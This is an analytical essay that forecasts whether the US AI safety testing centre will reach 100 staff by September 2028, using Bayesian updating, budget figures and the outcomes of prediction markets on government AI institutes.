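Britain's funding, chair, reporting line, summit and promises of access all appeared within eight weeks in 2023. Suppose each of these five signals had a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.5, and a forecaster began with a 25% probability that Britain would build a working institute. Dividing the starting odds of 1 to 3 by 0.5 five times gives 32 to 3, or 91%. But if all five followed from one decision by the Prime Minister, they amount to one signal, and the forecast should rise only to 40%. The 91% forecast would have looked better afterwards, because Britain did build a working institute, but it would still have been wrong to count one signal five times.

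The remedy is to ask how surprising each new signal is, given the ones already seen. Suppose that, among governments that have announced funding, 90% of those whose capacity grows also name a prominent chair, as do 75% of those whose capacity doesn't. Naming the chair then multiplies the odds of growth by 0.9/0.75, or 1.2, even if it would have doubled them as the first signal.

Bad news can also have a common cause. In early 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, the US centre's director left, and news outlets reported that layoffs were coming at NIST. Meyer (2025) concluded in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* that the centre seemed effectively finished. All three events followed from the change of president, and the centre survived them.

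*Robert Cousineau's Shortform* describes betting that the centre would close because Trump had revoked the order behind it. Cousineau sold at a modest profit after finding that the centre depended on the order less than expected and had not closed.

### How public forecasts about these bodies turned out

Two Manifold questions on the centre's survival resolved in opposite ways after it was renamed in June 2025. *Will the US AISI cease to exist under trump?* resolved yes that month, although its creator later wondered whether that was right. *If Trump is elected, will the shutdown of the US AI Safety Institute …?*, which concerned an announcement during 2025, resolved no in January 2026 because a moderator judged that the new centre was the same organisation restructured. In mid-December 2025, traders on that question still put the chance of a shutdown at 48%, but by then they were mostly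 forecasting how someone would interpret the question.

The question on fiscal 2026 money was better written because its terms excluded authorisations. Traders on Manifold gave an increase a 34% chance in September 2024 and 26% in July 2025. Congress set a maximum of $10 million, the same as in 2025, so the answer should be no. The traders were right to doubt an increase, but one question is little evidence of their skill.

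In May 2026, traders on Manifold's *Will the EU AI Act lead to an enforcement action …?* put the chance of an enforcement action involving a leading AI company in 2026 at 63%. A formal request for information counts. In August the AI Office sent requests to more than 30 companies, according to GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*, which should be enough for the market to resolve yes. That result could still be disputed, because the announcement has to concern a developer of the most capable models and, according to Nemko Digital's *EU orders leading AI labs to detail security practices*, the Commission did not name the recipients.

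Forecasters have been more sceptical about American law. In December 2025 the consensus on RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* gave a 1% chance that a federal law regulating AI would pass before the year ended, an easy forecast with 26 days left. In October 2025 forecasters on the site Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the federal government would require safety checks on AI models before 20 January 2029. In July 2026, a month after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, 820 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order in 2026?* put the chance at 21%. The page listed a "watered down" order as a reason the chance was low.

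None of these questions asks about staff, which is easier to count than survival or safety and closer to a body's ability to test.

### Will the US centre have 100 staff on 30 September 2028?

The Manifold disputes are a good reason to settle the wording first. Here, "staff in post" means employees of the centre (under any name), or of any successor that takes over its testing, plus people on full-time loan from other agencies. Contractors, guest researchers and empty posts don't count.

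The centre's current size is uncertain. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes six teams as small but gives no headcount. Three rough estimates are possible:

- Transformer reported in July 2026 that UK AISI had more than three times the centre's staff. UK AISI had about 200 people, which puts the centre below 67. If Transformer was using the lower British figure of about 100, the centre had fewer than 34.
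- At the all-in cost per person that IFP assumes, the centre's $15 million for 2026 would pay for about 43 people, or 33 after allowing for other overheads, contracts and computing.
- NIST had 93 approved posts in 2026 for all its AI work, of which the centre is only a part.

A working figure of 40 seems reasonable, with a plausible range of 25 to 65. At 40, the centre would need 60 more people in just under 22 months, or about 2.8 a month on top of replacing anyone who leaves. That pace is possible, since UK AISI added nearly three technical staff a month and the EU AI Office added 3.3 staff of all kinds, but the centre would have to start hiring almost at once.

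Money is a bigger obstacle. The 34 new posts in the president's 2027 request have an average salary of about $146,000, or $199,000 with benefits. At that rate, 100 people would cost about $20 million a year, before any computing or equipment. The requested $27 million could cover that, but NIST plans to spend only about a third of the increase on pay and benefits in the first year. Adding 34 people to the centre's 40 would bring it to 74, still short of 100. Even if the full request were granted, NIST would have 127 posts for all its AI work, and the centre would need nearly four-fifths of them to reach 100.

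#### A starting probability

Two of the five bodies in these cases, UK AISI's technical team and the EU AI Office, more than doubled their staff in about two years. EPA's chemicals office barely grew, the FDA's review staff took eight years to grow by three-quarters, and there is no sign that the US centre has doubled since 2024. That rate of 40% is probably too high a starting point, because people study Britain and the EU partly because they built something, and most small government offices never double. Halving it to 20% is a judgement. The risk from a change of president is smaller than it was in 2024, because the forecast date falls before the next presidential election.

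#### Updating on the three signals

Like the one for the chair, the multipliers in the table compare futures where the centre reaches 100 staff with futures where it doesn't. All of these multipliers are judgements, not measurements. The first three rows give the forecast for early December 2026, and the last three show how it would rise if good news followed.

| | Sceptical | Central | Hopeful |
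|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| No full-year budget and no team hiring | ×0.4 → 4% | ×0.5 → 11% | ×0.7 → 23% |
| No permanent director | ×0.7 → 3% | ×0.8 → 9% | ×0.9 → 21% |
| If Congress provides $27 million for fiscal 2027 | ×2 → 6% | ×3 → 23% | ×4 → 52% |
| If the centre also has 70 staff on 30 September 2027 | ×2 → 11% | ×2.5 → 43% | ×3 → 76% |
| If a permanent director has also served for six months | ×1.1 → 12% | ×1.3 → 49% | ×1.5 → 83% |

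The central forecast is therefore 9%, with 3% and 21% as the sceptical and hopeful versions.

The missing budget and the hiring freeze share a row because the missing budget probably explains much of the freeze. All six teams were marked as not hiring on 30 September 2026, the day before stopgap funding began, and an agency on stopgap funding can rarely expand. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* had earlier invited a wide range of AI experts to get in touch about jobs and other roles, but an open invitation commits an agency to little. Counting the freeze as independent evidence, with another factor of ×0.5, and the missing director as ×0.7 would cut the central forecast from 9% to about 4%.

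The appointment of a permanent director has little weight in this forecast because an acting director can also recruit, and because the same struggle over who controls the centre may be delaying both the appointment and the hiring. A permanent director would matter more in a forecast of what the centre publishes.

The ×3 for the budget comes from assuming that Congress provides $27 million in 60% of the cases where the centre reaches 100 staff and in 20% of the others. Together with the 9% forecast, this implies a 24% chance that Congress provides the money. Readers who find that too optimistic can change the weights. If Congress settles on $10 million for the year instead, the same assumptions halve the odds of reaching 100 staff, and the forecast falls to 5%.

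A sceptic would point out that $27 million pays for about 74 people, so reaching 100 requires a second increase in fiscal 2028. Two increases in a row are hard to expect after Congress gave Biden a fifth of the sum he requested. The hopeful case depends on an unusual event. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that a frightening incident could suddenly create interest in "beefing up" the centre. Some lawmakers have also discussed moving it to a larger department, such as Energy, where it might absorb existing teams and pass 100 without hiring many people. This possibility is the main reason not to go much below the sceptic's 3%.

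The starting probability matters about as much as the evidence so far. With the central weights, starting at 10% instead of 20% gives a forecast of 4%, and starting at 30% gives 15%.

#### When to update

| Date | What to look for |
|---|---|
| 11 December 2026 | a full-year budget, the sum for the centre, and whether it is a minimum or a maximum |
| 3 January 2027 | the end of the current Congress, when Obernolte's bill lapses unless it has passed |
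| from 1 February 2027 | the president's request for fiscal 2028 |
| 30 September 2027 | whether at least 70 people are in post, and whether any team is hiring |
| October 2027 to March 2028 | the enacted budget for fiscal 2028 |
| end of June 2028 | the last point at which new posts are likely to be filled in time |

The lapse of Obernolte's bill should change the forecast very little, because its $20 million would not pay for 100 people and a working testing programme. Transformer reports that a House rule kept members from raising that sum above a ceiling set by the appropriations committee. A higher ceiling at the start of the new Congress would be better news for the centre than another bill that proposes a large sum in its first draft.

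The fiscal 2028 request matters more than most because it will show whether the administration wants the centre to keep growing. A request of $27 million or less would make 100 staff very unlikely without help from another agency. A request near the $84 million that IFP recommends would multiply the odds of reaching 100 by perhaps 1.5 until Congress acted on it. The enactment of that year's budget is the most important date in the table, but it could come late. If Congress provides the money only in March 2028 and each new post takes three months to fill, the new staff will arrive in June on average, and a further delay of a few months would mean missing the target.
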